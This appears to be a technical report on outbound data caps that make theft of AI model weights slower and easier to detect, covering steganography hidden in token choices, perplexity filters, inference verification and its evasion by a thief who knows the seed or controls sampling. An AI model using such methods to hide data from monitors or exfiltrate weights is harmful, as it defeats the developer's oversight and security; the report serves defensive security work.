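A cap doesn't limit connections that its designers forgot. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that stolen weights could also leave through management networks, the separate networks that staff use to restart or repair servers when the main connection is down. If a management network has its own 1-gigabit link to the outside, a 2-bit copy of the weights could leave through it in 33 minutes. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Lava Labs lists insecure management networks among the top ten risks to AI data centers.

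To find such routes, the developer has to compare its existing connections with those it has approved. NSA's *Network and Environment Pillar* gives an example in which an organization maps its data flows and discovers several unexpected connections. The organization then permits only approved connections and, in a later review, finds a device trying to reach something outside its assigned role.

Inspecting a sample of servers isn't enough. If one of the reference site's 1,250 servers has a forgotten connection, inspecting 300 at random would find it only 24% of the time. Random inspection works much better against a widespread fault. If 1% of the servers have a forgotten connection, inspecting 300 would almost always find at least one.

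Developers can also set the cap too high by basing it on past peaks. Sharma and colleagues set Snowflake's limits at multiples of the highest usual levels of traffic, so few customers reached them. That works for preventing one customer from slowing down the others, but it lets a thief send out far more data than normal. If the reference site limited its speed to twice the normal peak, a thief could take the full file in four hours and a 2-bit copy in one. Past traffic may also include a theft already in progress, in which case the new cap would allow it to continue.

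The opposite mistake is to leave the cap unchanged after traffic falls. If the reference site compressed its replies from 1 TB to 90 GB a day but kept the 1 TB cap, a thief could use the other 910 GB without delaying anyone and finish a 2-bit copy of the weights in less than seven hours.

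## Detecting theft hidden in permitted traffic

Even a cap that works perfectly lets replies through, and a patient thief can hide stolen data in them. The developer therefore needs ways to detect hidden data and to limit how much of it an ordinary-looking reply can carry.

### Hiding data in a choice of words

Thieves can use steganography, which means hiding data inside messages that look ordinary. A language model usually has several reasonable next tokens, and it picks one partly at random. If a thief's software makes that choice instead, the choice can carry data. In the simplest case that Rinberg and colleagues describe, the most likely token stands for 0 and the second most likely for 1. Each token then carries one bit, and the text still reads naturally.

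The randomness of a model's normal replies limits how much data a thief can hide this way. If the model would answer a question in one of eight equally likely ways, the choice among them can carry three bits, because 2³ = 8. If it would always give the same answer, hiding any data in the reply would make it differ from the normal one.

Compression gives a rough estimate of this limit, since on average no compressor can shrink text below its randomness. Rinberg's adapters encoded chatbot replies in about 1.4 bits per token, so similar replies can hide at most that much. The reference site's cap of 1 TB a day allows 500 billion tokens, which could hide at most about 90 GB a day, enough to send out a 2-bit copy of the weights in under three days. A thief could hide more data per token by requesting unusually random output, such as a list of random numbers.

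A filter that checks only the text can't reliably detect data hidden in it. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 proof that, for any efficient filter, some method can hide data at close to the maximum rate while triggering the filter hardly more often than ordinary text does. That method may need too much computing to be practical, but the result suggests that a strong defense has to reduce the randomness available to the thief.

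### Format rules and request matching

Simple checks can still force the thief to use slower methods. A device at the boundary can reject anything that isn't a valid token in an expected field, which keeps stolen data out of the formatting around each message. It can also pad replies to standard lengths. These rules don't limit which valid tokens a reply contains, so a thief could still send stolen data encoded as a meaningless string of tokens.

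Requiring every reply to match a request forces the thief to generate a lot of traffic. At 2 KB per reply, stealing a 2-bit copy would take 125 million requests even if the replies contained only stolen data. If only 0.5% of each reply could carry hidden data, the thief would need 25 billion requests, as many as the reference site answers in 50 days. The thief also has to receive the replies, so if the thief's accounts received 1% of the site's replies, the theft would take 5,000 days. Identity checks on heavy users would make it harder to open enough accounts.

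### Perplexity filters

Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed running a small language model over all outgoing text and flagging anything it finds surprising. The measure of surprise is perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(average bits per token)

Text that the small model can encode in 1.4 bits per token has a perplexity of about 2.6. Random tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072 would have a perplexity of at least 131,072, so the filter would easily catch raw weights sent as tokens.

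The filter can make many mistakes and still be useful. Karvonen calculated that if the developer let out 100 MB of flagged text each day, a thief held to that limit would need 20,000 days to send 2 TB. At the reference site, 100 MB is a ten-thousandth of the daily traffic, and a 2-bit copy of the weights would take 2,500 days to send at that rate. The filter can also run after replies have left, which avoids delaying users, but it can then only raise an alarm. Images and audio are harder to check because the small model has to predict something other than text.

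A commenter on the post argued that compression is strictly better than a perplexity filter. Low-perplexity text compresses well, so the developer could compress it and set a hard limit on the number of bits. A shared seed could reduce those bits further by removing much of the strong model's own randomness, which a perplexity filter has to allow for. The commenter also pointed out that an attacker who controls the choice of tokens can hide data in fluent text.

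The reply was that the two methods can work together if the filter runs before compression. This helps when the attacker controls some of the servers but not the filter or the compressor. Colleagues had also found a major trade-off between how natural text looks and how much data it can hide, according to the reply, which gave no figures.

The filter's usefulness depends on who controls the compressor. An attacker who controls it can make encrypted data come out of the decompressor as fluent text, so a filter on either side is little help. If the developer controls it, meaningless text compresses so badly that it quickly uses up the cap, and the filter mainly helps to identify the server or account responsible.

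### Re-running a sample of replies

A stronger method, inference verification, takes away most of the randomness that a thief needs. Anyone with the prompt, the weights and the seed for the model's random choices can work out which token should come next. Rinberg and colleagues use this in four steps:

1. The machine that connects the inference servers to users logs each prompt, reply and seed.
2. A trusted machine, the checker, takes a random sample from the log.
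3. The checker runs the model on each sampled request and scores how likely each token in the reply was, given the seed.
4. The security team investigates replies with unusual scores.

The checker runs the prompt and the finished reply through the model together, which produces predictions for every position at once, so it doesn't have to generate the reply again. If it did, one different token could change the rest of the reply. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR*, a paper on checking AI services, that models often process text this way three to five times faster than they generate it.

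Many inference programs choose each token by adding a random number to the model's score for every candidate and taking the highest total:

total for token i = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, gᵢ is the random number generated from the seed for that token, and T is the temperature, which controls how much the random numbers matter. The next table shows an invented example in which T = 1 and the model is completing "The cat sat on the".

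| Candidate | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 5.00 | 0.20 | 5.20 |
| sofa | 4.60 | 0.59 | 5.19 |
| roof | 1.50 | −0.30 | 1.20 |

The checker predicts "mat". If the reply has "sofa" instead, the gap between the totals is only 0.01, which a rounding difference could explain. If it has "roof", the gap is 4.00, which is much harder to explain. Someone without the seed would see nothing odd about "roof", because the model picks it about 2% of the time.

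### Why honest servers don't match exactly

The checker can't reject every reply that has a different token, because servers don't always give identical results. The small numerical differences that can garble arithmetic coding occur here too. They arise because computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and servers don't always add in the same order. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can even send a token to a different expert.

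These differences rarely change the chosen token. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched, and that where they didn't, usually only two or three alternatives were plausible. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times. At about 95% of the points in the replies, the same token came next every time. The figure was 99.8% when they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own equipment, so running a large, busy service probably causes much of the variation.

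Developers can remove most of these differences on fixed hardware by using software that always adds numbers in the same order, though this tends to slow the service. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest a fixed rule for near-ties, such as taking the first candidate in alphabetical order. Developers would still need to log and re-run replies to check whether a server had followed the rule.

### The limit on hidden data

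A thief who wants to avoid detection can use only tokens that the checker would accept. This limits how much a reply of n tokens can hide:

hidden bits ≤ log₂|A₁| + log₂|A₂| + … + log₂|Aₙ|

Aₜ is the set of tokens that the checker would accept at position t, and |Aₜ| is the number of tokens in it. A position with one acceptable token can carry no hidden data, and a position with two can carry one bit. A 500-token reply with two acceptable tokens at ten positions and one everywhere else can therefore carry at most 10 hidden bits, while 500 freely chosen tokens could carry about 8,500.

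Rinberg and colleagues also prove a more general version. If the checker rejects any n-token reply whose probability, given the seed, is below 2^(−rn), then at most 2^(rn) replies can pass, because probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Choosing among those replies conveys at most r bits per token. This limit holds whatever method the thief uses, even if an accomplice outside knows the seed and the model's exact probabilities.

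The developer can tighten the limit by keeping the random numbers on a trusted machine and releasing each one only as the server writes the next token. The server then can't search ahead for replies with many near-ties. If a share p of positions have q acceptable tokens each and the rest have one, the limit is only slightly above p·log₂q bits per token. With two acceptable tokens at 2% of positions, the reference site could leak about 1.25 GB a day, so leaking a 2-bit copy of the weights would take 200 days.

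### Results on four models

Rinberg and colleagues tested their method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters: two Llama models and two mixture-of-experts Qwen models. Each model answered 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, writing up to 500 tokens per answer. The team counted how many tokens the checker would accept at each position and calculated the most data a thief could hide, without attempting an actual theft.

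The likelihood score alone wasn't reliable enough, because about 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible score on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model. The team added a second test based on how highly the model ranks the token before the random numbers are applied. A token that fails the first test but ranks near the top counts as suspicious. With the cutoff at eight, such a token can carry at most three bits. A token that fails both tests counts as dangerous, because it could be almost any token in the vocabulary and so carry about 17 bits.

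With both tests running on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could hide data in less than 0.5% of the traffic, or about 0.09 bits per token. This result is the basis for the earlier estimate that stealing the 1 TB file would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the false-positive rate as 10⁻² in its abstract and 10⁻²% in its introduction. Its plots use percent, so the correct figure is 0.01%, or one honest token in 10,000. That rate counts only tokens classed as dangerous, and the settings allowed up to another 0.5% of tokens to be classed as suspicious.

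Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens made the results only slightly worse. But the 0.5% is an average over ordinary prompts, and a thief can choose prompts that produce more near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues say it is still unknown how much this would help the thief. Before relying on the 200-day figure, a developer should test the checker on prompts chosen to defeat it.

Detection also depends on the checker's hardware. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault in which the software ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens and picked one of the top two at random. A thief who controlled those picks could hide about 0.01 bits per token. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a checker that had to allow for two types of GPU couldn't use the average score to distinguish this fault from differences between honest runs. It could when it used the same equipment as the server, or when the scoring gave more weight to rare,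 large gaps.

### Combining evidence from many replies

Rinberg and colleagues left the choice of alarm rule to the developer. An alarm that goes off at the first token flagged as dangerous would be useless, because at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 tokens, 250 replies of 280 tokens each (70,000 tokens) would produce about seven false positives. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports that this rule, tested on four models, raised a false alarm in at least 98% of theft-free runs of 250 replies.

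Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead combine weak evidence across replies. Their test asks whether each reply contains a mismatched token with a gap above a certain size. They use honest replies to estimate an upper limit, q, on how often this happens. An evidence score starts at 1, and after each reply they multiply it by

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The number λ sets how much each reply changes the score, and it depends only on earlier replies. If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, a reply with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and a reply without one halves it. The full test averages seven such scores, each for a different gap size.

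Honest traffic doesn't raise the score on average, so the chance that the score ever reaches the alarm level of 200 is at most 0.5%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts. Adding 0.5% for the chance that q is too low brings the total risk of a false alarm to at most 1%. This assumes that the prompts, model and equipment haven't changed since the developer measured the honest replies.

The test caught a thief who didn't know the seed in every run on all four models, typically after 6 to 14 replies, with no false alarms. It did much worse against a thief who knew the seed, because such a thief can make changes that look like ordinary rounding differences. The next table gives the fastest leak that the test missed in most runs. The last column assumes that all 500 billion tokens a day at the reference site carry hidden data.

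| Model | Honest tokens that differ | Fastest leak missed in most runs (bits per token) | Time to steal a 2-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.010 | 388 days |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.018 | 220 days |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.030 | 132 days |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.046 | 86 days |

For the last two models, the team tried no faster leaks by such a thief, so the test might miss those too. Both are mixture-of-experts models and produce more differences even without theft, which gives a thief more to imitate, but four models are too few to show that the design is the cause.

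A real developer could probably do better than the table suggests. Each run covered only 250 replies, and the team estimated the honest rates from 125, so it had to set q well above the rates it observed. A developer with millions of honest replies could set q much closer to the true rate. Withholding token probabilities from users would also help, because the simulated thief's accomplice needed those probabilities to recover the data. A thief could get around this, but only by sending less data per token.

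### What verification depends on

The limit on hidden data applies only if several other parts of the system work.

| Assumption | What a thief can do if it fails | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The log records every reply exactly as sent | Send stolen data and log an honest reply in its place | Keep the log outside the inference servers' control |
| Nobody can predict or influence the sample | Put unlimited data in replies that the checker will skip | Choose the sample on a trusted machine |
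| A trusted source generates the seeds | Choose seeds so that honest-looking replies carry data | Don't let users or inference servers set seeds, and limit retries |
| The checker runs the correct code | Make it approve everything | Use several checkers run by separate teams |
| There are no side channels | Send data through timing or other signals without changing any tokens | Send replies at a steady pace and isolate the hardware |

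If the thief can choose the seeds, the checker may find nothing wrong because every token is exactly what its seed should produce. It would be just as damaging if the thief knew which 1% of replies the developer would check, because the other 99% could then carry nothing but stolen data.

The checker also needs its own copy of the weights, so it becomes another target. But it has very little to send out, so the developer can cap its outbound data far more tightly than that of the inference servers. A one-bit verdict on each of 100,000 replies a day comes to 12.5 KB, and at that rate it would take more than 50,000 years to send out a copy of the model compressed to 2 bits per weight.

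Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference, also complicates the check. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any draft that is likely enough, which gives a thief more tokens to choose from. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that future systems could check the small model's drafts as well.

### How many replies to check

If a share f of replies contain hidden data, the number of replies the developer must sample to include at least one of them with probability c is

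n = ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − f)

For f = 1% and c = 99%, this is about 460 replies. One altered reply may not be enough to reveal a careful thief. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that collecting 100 altered replies with the same confidence takes 12,460 replies. Collecting 1,000 would take about 108,000, or 0.02% of the 500 million replies the reference site sends each day.

Checking a reply takes no more computing than producing it did, so checking a 0.02% sample would need the equivalent of about two of the site's 10,000 GPUs. But the checker must hold the 1 TB model in memory, so it needs at least one server with eight large GPUs, or 0.08% of the site's total. Checking every reply would take a tenth to a third of the computing the site uses to write them, plus the computing needed to read every prompt again.

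How the developer groups the sampled replies matters as much as how many it samples. A daily sample of 108,000 replies from 1,250 servers is about 86 per server. If a thief without the seed altered every reply from one server, the test by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues would typically catch it within four hours. If the thief instead altered 1% of the replies from every server, each server's results would look almost normal. Grouping by account would separate the thief's traffic again, but a 0.02% sample would rarely include two replies from the same account. The developer could sample the heaviest users more often, since a thief needs many replies. If each server's test has a 1% risk of a false alarm over the life of the system, the developer should expect up to 12 or 13 false alarms in total.

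When the evidence points to a server or an account, the developer can isolate the server, limit the account's output or ask the user to explain the traffic. The developer must act quickly if the thief stops hiding and fills every reply with stolen data, because a 2-bit copy could leave in two hours even under the reference site's speed and volume limits. A checker that reviews the log once a day might not run until the theft is over. If it spread the same 108,000 checks evenly over the day, it would examine 75 replies a minute and find the problem almost immediately, leaving the security team most of the two hours to cut the connection.

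## Counting the cost in throughput, delay and computing

A cap above a site's peak demand costs it no output. A cap below the peak holds back whatever users request above the limit:

output held back = total of (demand − cap) over all the times when demand exceeds the cap

The site can send that output later or refuse the requests.

### When demand exceeds the cap

Suppose the reference site limits its outbound speed to its average rate, about 42 GB an hour, and can't save unused allowance for later. During the four peak hours users request 500 GB, but only 167 GB can leave. The other 333 GB, a third of the day's output, has to wait. Over the next 20 hours users request 25 GB an hour, which leaves 17 GB an hour for the backlog, so the site finishes clearing it just as the next peak begins.

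If replies leave in the order the model wrote them, a reply from the end of the peak waits eight hours, and the average wait over the whole day is four hours. Delays this long would ruin a live chat but may not matter for overnight work. *Shift Parallelism* (2025) separates interactive requests, where response time matters to the user, from batch requests, which arrive thousands to millions at a time and need only high total speed. A site that sends interactive replies first could run chat normally under this cap if two-thirds of its peak output were batch work. If only a quarter were, it would have to refuse 208 GB of interactive replies a day. It should refuse them before the model starts writing, to avoid wasting computation on text that nobody receives.

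The next table shows the trade for a constant speed limit when the site refuses everything above it.

| Cap, relative to average demand | Output lost | Time to steal the full file | Time to steal a 2-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (the peak) | None | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 2 times | 17% | 12 hours | 3 hours |
| Equal | 33% | 24 hours | 6 hours |
| 0.6 times (off-peak demand) | 40% | 40 hours | 10 hours |
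| 0.3 times | 70% | 80 hours | 20 hours |

Lowering the cap from the average to the off-peak level removes only another 7% of output, because it affects just the four peak hours. Lowering it further reduces output all day.

Real demand also varies over the week and the year. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 6.1 billion requests to a platform that hosts thousands of models. Traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (Universal Time) and lower overnight and on weekends. If the reference site sent 1.1 TB each weekday and 750 GB on each weekend day, it would average 1 TB a day. Under a cap set at that average, the backlog would grow by 100 GB every weekday and would not clear until the end of the weekend.

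### Delay below the cap

Replies start to slow down before demand reaches the cap, because they don't become ready at even intervals. When several are ready at once, all but one have to wait. The simplest queueing formula estimates the effect:

average time to send a reply = time on an empty link ÷ (1 − utilization)

Utilization is the share of the link's capacity in use. At 50% utilization a reply takes twice as long as on an empty link, and at 90% it takes ten times as long. At 100% the formula gives an infinite delay, so a cap must be slightly above the peak rate.

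For text, these multiples apply to a very short sending time. At the reference site's peak rate of 278 megabits per second, a 2 KB reply takes 0.06 milliseconds to send on an empty link and 0.6 milliseconds at 90% utilization. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) lists hosted models that write between 57 and 215 tokens a second, or one token every 5 to 18 milliseconds, so users wouldn't notice the wait. But on a link that carried only 1 MB images, each image would take 29 milliseconds with the link empty, 0.3 seconds at 90% utilization and almost 3 seconds at 99%.

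The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that reply lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which longer replies are steadily rarer. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) checked both assumptions against 3.5 billion requests to Alibaba's cloud service. Reply lengths fit the exponential distribution well for most of the ordinary language models, but arrivals often came in bursts, and no single statistical pattern described them all. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) warns that classical queueing formulas often fail to describe how real systems perform.

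A standard correction for bunched arrivals multiplies the waiting part of the delay by (a² + 1) ÷ 2, where a is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their average. For independent arrivals, a is 1. If a is 2, the wait is 2.5 times as long, and the 2 KB reply takes about 1.4 milliseconds at 90% utilization, which is still too short to notice. *FineServe* (2026) found clear bunching at the scale of milliseconds only among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so a large protected model may not have this extra delay.

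Bursts that last for seconds or minutes matter more. If one customer submits a million requests and the 2 KB replies are all ready at once, they fill the link for almost a minute at the peak rate. Xiang and colleagues traced most bursts to a few large customers, so a site could give those customers' batch work lower priority to protect everyone else. They also found that the average length of replies could vary by up to 46% over a day, so a developer who forecasts only the number of requests could set the cap too low.

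Sending tokens in groups of ten, as Greenblatt suggested in the post for Redwood Research, adds more delay than the queue does. A model that generates 57 to 215 tokens a second takes 0.05 to 0.18 seconds to produce ten. Greenblatt thought this would be only slightly worse for users.

### What compression costs to run

Compressing replies with a weak language model saves bandwidth but uses more computing, because the model has to run on both sides of the boundary. In *Waiting to Decompress*, Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues measured the method's speed and price on 100 MB samples of Wikipedia text and Python code. On one NVIDIA L40S GPU, which costs $0.804 an hour to rent, a model with half a billion parameters processed about 59 KB of text a second and shrank the Wikipedia text to about an eighth of its size.

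The reference site's 500 billion tokens a day would take up 2 TB as plain text, or 257 GB after this compression. Encoding them would keep 393 of these GPUs busy on average, and decoding would take about as many again. Peak demand is three times the average, so the site would need about 2,360 GPUs for both tasks. The rental price requires a three-year commitment, so the developer would pay for all of them around the clock, at a total of about $45,500 a day, or 9 cents per million tokens.

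RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost no more than $5 per million tokens. Compression would add about 2% to that. If inference now costs a tenth as much, compression would add closer to 20%, although cheaper GPUs would also reduce the cost of compression.

Better compression costs much more. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* used a weak model with 7 billion parameters for its adapter results, 14 times as many as the model in this estimate. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of parameters, it would be about $1.27 per million tokens, a quarter of RAND's figure.

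Comparing model sizes gives similar shares, because the computing per token grows roughly with the number of parameters a model uses. Suppose the reference site's model is a mixture of experts that uses 50 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. Running the half-billion-parameter compressor twice adds 2% to the computing per token, and running the 7-billion-parameter compressor twice adds 28%. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* called the computing needed to run a small model negligible next to that of the main model. This seems right for the smaller compressor but not for the larger one.

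Kipf and colleagues reach a less favorable conclusion about compression because they study archives, where it saves only on storage, which costs about $20 per terabyte per month. They calculate that compressing a file with a language model takes 10 years to pay for itself, or 120 years when compared with a conventional compression program. Their measured speed and rental price imply nearly 20 years rather than 10, so they may have assumed a faster system, in which case the costs above are too high. A developer under a tight cap has to compare the cost of compression with the cost of refusing customers. Cutting the reference site's output by a third would lose 167 billion tokens a day, which would cost up to $830,000 to produce at RAND's figure. Even the larger compressor costs less, at about $640,000 a day.

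Conventional compression takes less than a hundredth as much computing as the least demanding of the language models tested that compressed well. But it leaves files more than twice as large, and it would probably do worse on chat replies, which are too short to contain much repetition.

Compression can also delay replies. The speed that Kipf and colleagues measured comes from processing 256 pieces of text at once, so each piece advances at only about 58 tokens a second. That is just fast enough for the slowest hosted model in the range above. The average reply in the data from Nixon and colleagues was 412 tokens long. A model that writes 215 tokens a second would finish that reply in about 2 seconds, but decoding it would take about 7. The outer site can't decode different parts of a reply at once, because each token depends on the ones before it. Processing fewer replies on each GPU would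 speed up decoding but require more GPUs.

Kipf and colleagues fix the number of texts that a GPU processes at once so that the model's predictions are identical during encoding and decoding. In a live service, replies start and finish constantly, so a GPU would often run with some of its slots empty. The reference site's off-peak demand is a fifth of its peak, so most of its compression GPUs would be idle for 20 hours a day unless the developer found other work for them.

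The computing time also depends on how much text the weak model reads before it starts predicting. It can predict a reply better if it has read the user's prompt, but prompts are long. The requests that Nixon and colleagues studied contained 35.8 trillion input tokens and 2.5 trillion output tokens, or 14 to one. If the weak model read prompts four times as fast as it processes replies, reading them in full would make compression take about four and a half times as much computing time. The developer could have it read only the last part of each prompt. On Wikipedia text, letting the model look back 1,024 tokens instead of 128 improved compression by only 3% and more than halved the speed. Chat replies may benefit more from the extra text, because they often repeat names and phrases from the prompt.

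### Costs in staff time and lost services

Having ten engineers spend half a year mapping the site's outbound data flows would cost $2.5 million, assuming $500,000 per person per year. The smaller compressor would cost about $17 million a year. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles. Those employees were responsible for more than 100 new controls, and the company didn't say how much of their time went into outbound caps.

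Some of this work is useful even without a cap. Anthropic says the cap improved its understanding of its data flows and made access to the weights easier to monitor. It expects it may eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection, and it describes the cap as a step toward that. A developer with the same plans would have to map its data flows anyway. However, Anthropic did not quantify these benefits, and it has an interest in presenting its security work favorably.

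A tight cap also slows repairs. Suppose the reference site has a cap of 36 GB a day and reserves 1% for debugging. An engineer who needs a 10 GB recording of a fault would wait 28 days to get it out, compared with 80 seconds over an uncapped 1-gigabit link. In practice the engineer would go inside to study the recording. Under the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, people who enter secure areas unescorted need the highest clearance and have to work in pairs. Keeping two such people on duty at all times takes at least nine employees on 40-hour weeks. The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras and video calls in these areas, so the engineer couldn't share a screen with a colleague or supplier outside. These rules come from the SL5 standard rather than the cap, but a tight cap makes such visits more frequent.

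Researchers face similar limits. The SL5 draft allows them to work from offices in other cities, on the wider isolated network, but any data they receive from the enclave counts toward its cap. Those who need more data must run their programs inside the enclave. If the required testing and signing took an hour per version, a researcher who now tries 20 versions of a program a day could try at most eight, one after another, in an eight-hour day. Greenblatt expected the burden to be manageable for many types of research because the data never needs to leave the local network. A cap low enough to protect the weights is a bigger problem for a developer who needs to train one model across several sites, because it rules out most current methods of doing so.

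Some services need to send more data than a tight cap allows. If 1% of the reference site's 500 million daily replies included a 1 MB image, the images would total 5 TB a day, five times as much as all the text. A cap of 36 GB a day would be used up by 36,000 images. The developer would have to generate images and video outside the boundary, using models whose theft it could tolerate, or stop offering them.

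Attempts to save bandwidth may also affect some users more than others. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* warns that choosing replies that compress well could penalize text that is long for good reasons, such as explanations for learners, multilingual content and versions written for accessibility. Lossless compression avoids this problem.

### Five configurations compared

No AI developer appears to have published measurements of the traffic lost, delay added or computing used because of an outbound cap. Anthropic gave no such figures when it announced its own. The next table therefore gives figures calculated for the reference site from the compression results and prices above. Theft times assume the thief can use all the permitted traffic. Every configuration with a daily limit also has a speed limit slightly above its peak rate.

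| Configuration | Cap | Minimum theft time: full file / 2-bit copy | Output lost | Added delay | Added computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression, daily limit | 1 TB in any 24 hours | 24 hours / 2 hours | None | About 1 millisecond | None |
| No compression, constant speed | 93 megabits per second | 24 hours / 6 hours | A third if refused, none if delayed | 4 hours on average if delayed | None |
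| Half-billion-parameter compressor | 257 GB in any 24 hours | 3.8 days / 23 hours | None | 0.05 to 0.2 seconds | 2% |
| 7-billion-parameter compressor with adapters | 90 GB in any 24 hours | 11 days / 2.6 days | None | 0.05 to 0.2 seconds | 28% |
| The same, with 60% of output going to researchers inside | 36 GB in any 24 hours | 4 weeks / 1 week | None | 0.05 to 0.2 seconds | 11% |

The figures assume that demand is the same every day and that the compressor runs as fast as the main model. They leave out message overhead, room for growth, staff time and checks for hidden data, though those checks may need only one extra server. The small compressor's figures are less certain than the others because they come from Wikipedia text rather than chat replies.

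Holding the site to a constant average speed is a poor choice for a chat service. It cuts output by a third and lengthens the theft of a 2-bit copy from two hours to six, while the small compressor lengthens it to 23 hours with about 2% more computing. A site that does only batch work might still prefer the constant speed, since it could send everything a few hours late and run no extra models.

The larger compressor takes 14 times as much computing as the small one and makes theft take about three times as long. Fine-tuning the small compressor on the developer's own replies might achieve much of the same gain with far less computing. Kipf and colleagues expect specialized models to compress better but didn't test them. Moving researchers inside leaves less text to compress, which reduces the computing needed and makes theft take longer, but the developer then has to guard a second group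 of machines and the people who use them.

Theft would take less than two years in all of these configurations. Making the theft of a 2-bit copy take two years would require a cap of about 340 MB a day. Outside customers need 36 GB a day even with the larger compressor and the researchers inside, so the site would have to refuse about 99% of their requests under that cap.

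## Judging a developer's claim to have a cap

A developer that serves the public can rarely set a cap tight enough to rule out theft, so its cap probably only delays theft. The length of the delay depends on details that a general announcement leaves out. For example, if a site limits its outbound data to 10 TB a day, a thief could still take a 1 TB file in 2.4 hours.

### What developers have announced

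Anthropic has described its cap in several documents since May 2025, so its statements make a good test case. When it announced the controls that month, it expected to lower the limits until stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a fuller account from the same month, describes the cap as "experimental", while many of the other new measures followed established practice at security-conscious organizations. It gives no figure for the cap and no date for reaching Anthropic's goal.

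By February 2026, Anthropic listed the cap first among ten notable security controls in its *Risk Report* (2026) and no longer called it preliminary. The company wrote that limiting transfer rates makes stealing "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". This is more modest than the 2025 goal, since almost any limit makes theft take longer, and it does not show whether Anthropic has reached that goal.

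Anthropic has not promised to keep a cap of any particular size. Earlier editions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined ASL-3 partly through lists of required controls, but the company came to consider those lists too rigid. Anthropic now promises, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, that protections will be at least as strong as before, though it may change the specifics. Once it has described a safeguard in a risk report, it must keep to that description or report noteworthy changes, so readers should find out if it drops the cap. But the February description of the cap contains no number, so a much higher limit would still match it.

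In 2025, Anthropic presented isolated networks as a possible later step. According to *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety targets, the company planned to simulate at very small scale how its work would run on such networks. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase by four and a half months to focus on broader security improvements. It also said that, after early discussions, it was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

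In October, Anthropic (2026) reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had built prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, though it had not focused on matching physical security. It also planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". If those systems serve outside users, they will still need a cap, because their replies have to leave the environment.

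News reports in July 2025 described a different control at OpenAI, a deny-by-default rule that blocks outbound connections unless the company has approved them. This limits where data can go but not how much can be sent. A thief who hides data in replies to users could still send it as fast as the connection allows, because the rule has to permit those replies. The rule works well with a cap, since a short list of approved connections makes it easier to find and limit every outbound flow.

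### What laws and official standards ask for

Anthropic's policy is voluntary. The company covers laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in separate compliance documents, which an assessor would also have to read. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework for regulating advanced AI that counts the theft of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". Neither that definition nor SC-7(10), the US government control on which the SL5 draft bases its cap, sets a maximum rate for outbound data.

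Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding. Anthropic argues that developers will probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once AI systems can automate the work of large research teams, which it thinks could plausibly happen as soon as early 2027. The reference site sends out 7,300 times as much data as RAND's example limit for SL4 allows. However, Anthropic says it can't commit unconditionally to following the recommendations on its own.

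### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can start by checking the theft time behind a claim. Suppose a developer says that stealing its model would take at least 30 days. For a 1 TB file, that implies a cap of about 33 GB a day. The next table shows how the theft time shrinks as the assessor learns more, with each row adding to the one above it.

| What the assessor learns | Minimum theft time |
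|---|---|
| The developer assumed that a thief needs the full 1 TB file | 30 days |
| A thief could use a 250 GB copy, at 2 bits per parameter | 7.5 days |
| Ten sites hold the same model, each with its own 33 GB cap | 18 hours |
| Each site also sends out 125 GB of logs a day that don't count toward the cap | Under 4 hours |

A developer that has considered only one site and the full weight file could claim in good faith to have a cap. The assessor therefore needs to know which machines are inside the capped boundary, how the cap compares with the smallest copy of the weights a thief could use, and which outbound traffic is exempt. A network diagram is good evidence only if someone has checked it against the actual connections.

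An assessor who asks only whether a safeguard exists can miss its exemptions. In May 2025, the month it announced its outbound cap, Anthropic also began using filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the figures in its August 2026 risk report. The filters are separate from the outbound cap, so this gap isn't evidence of a hole in the cap.

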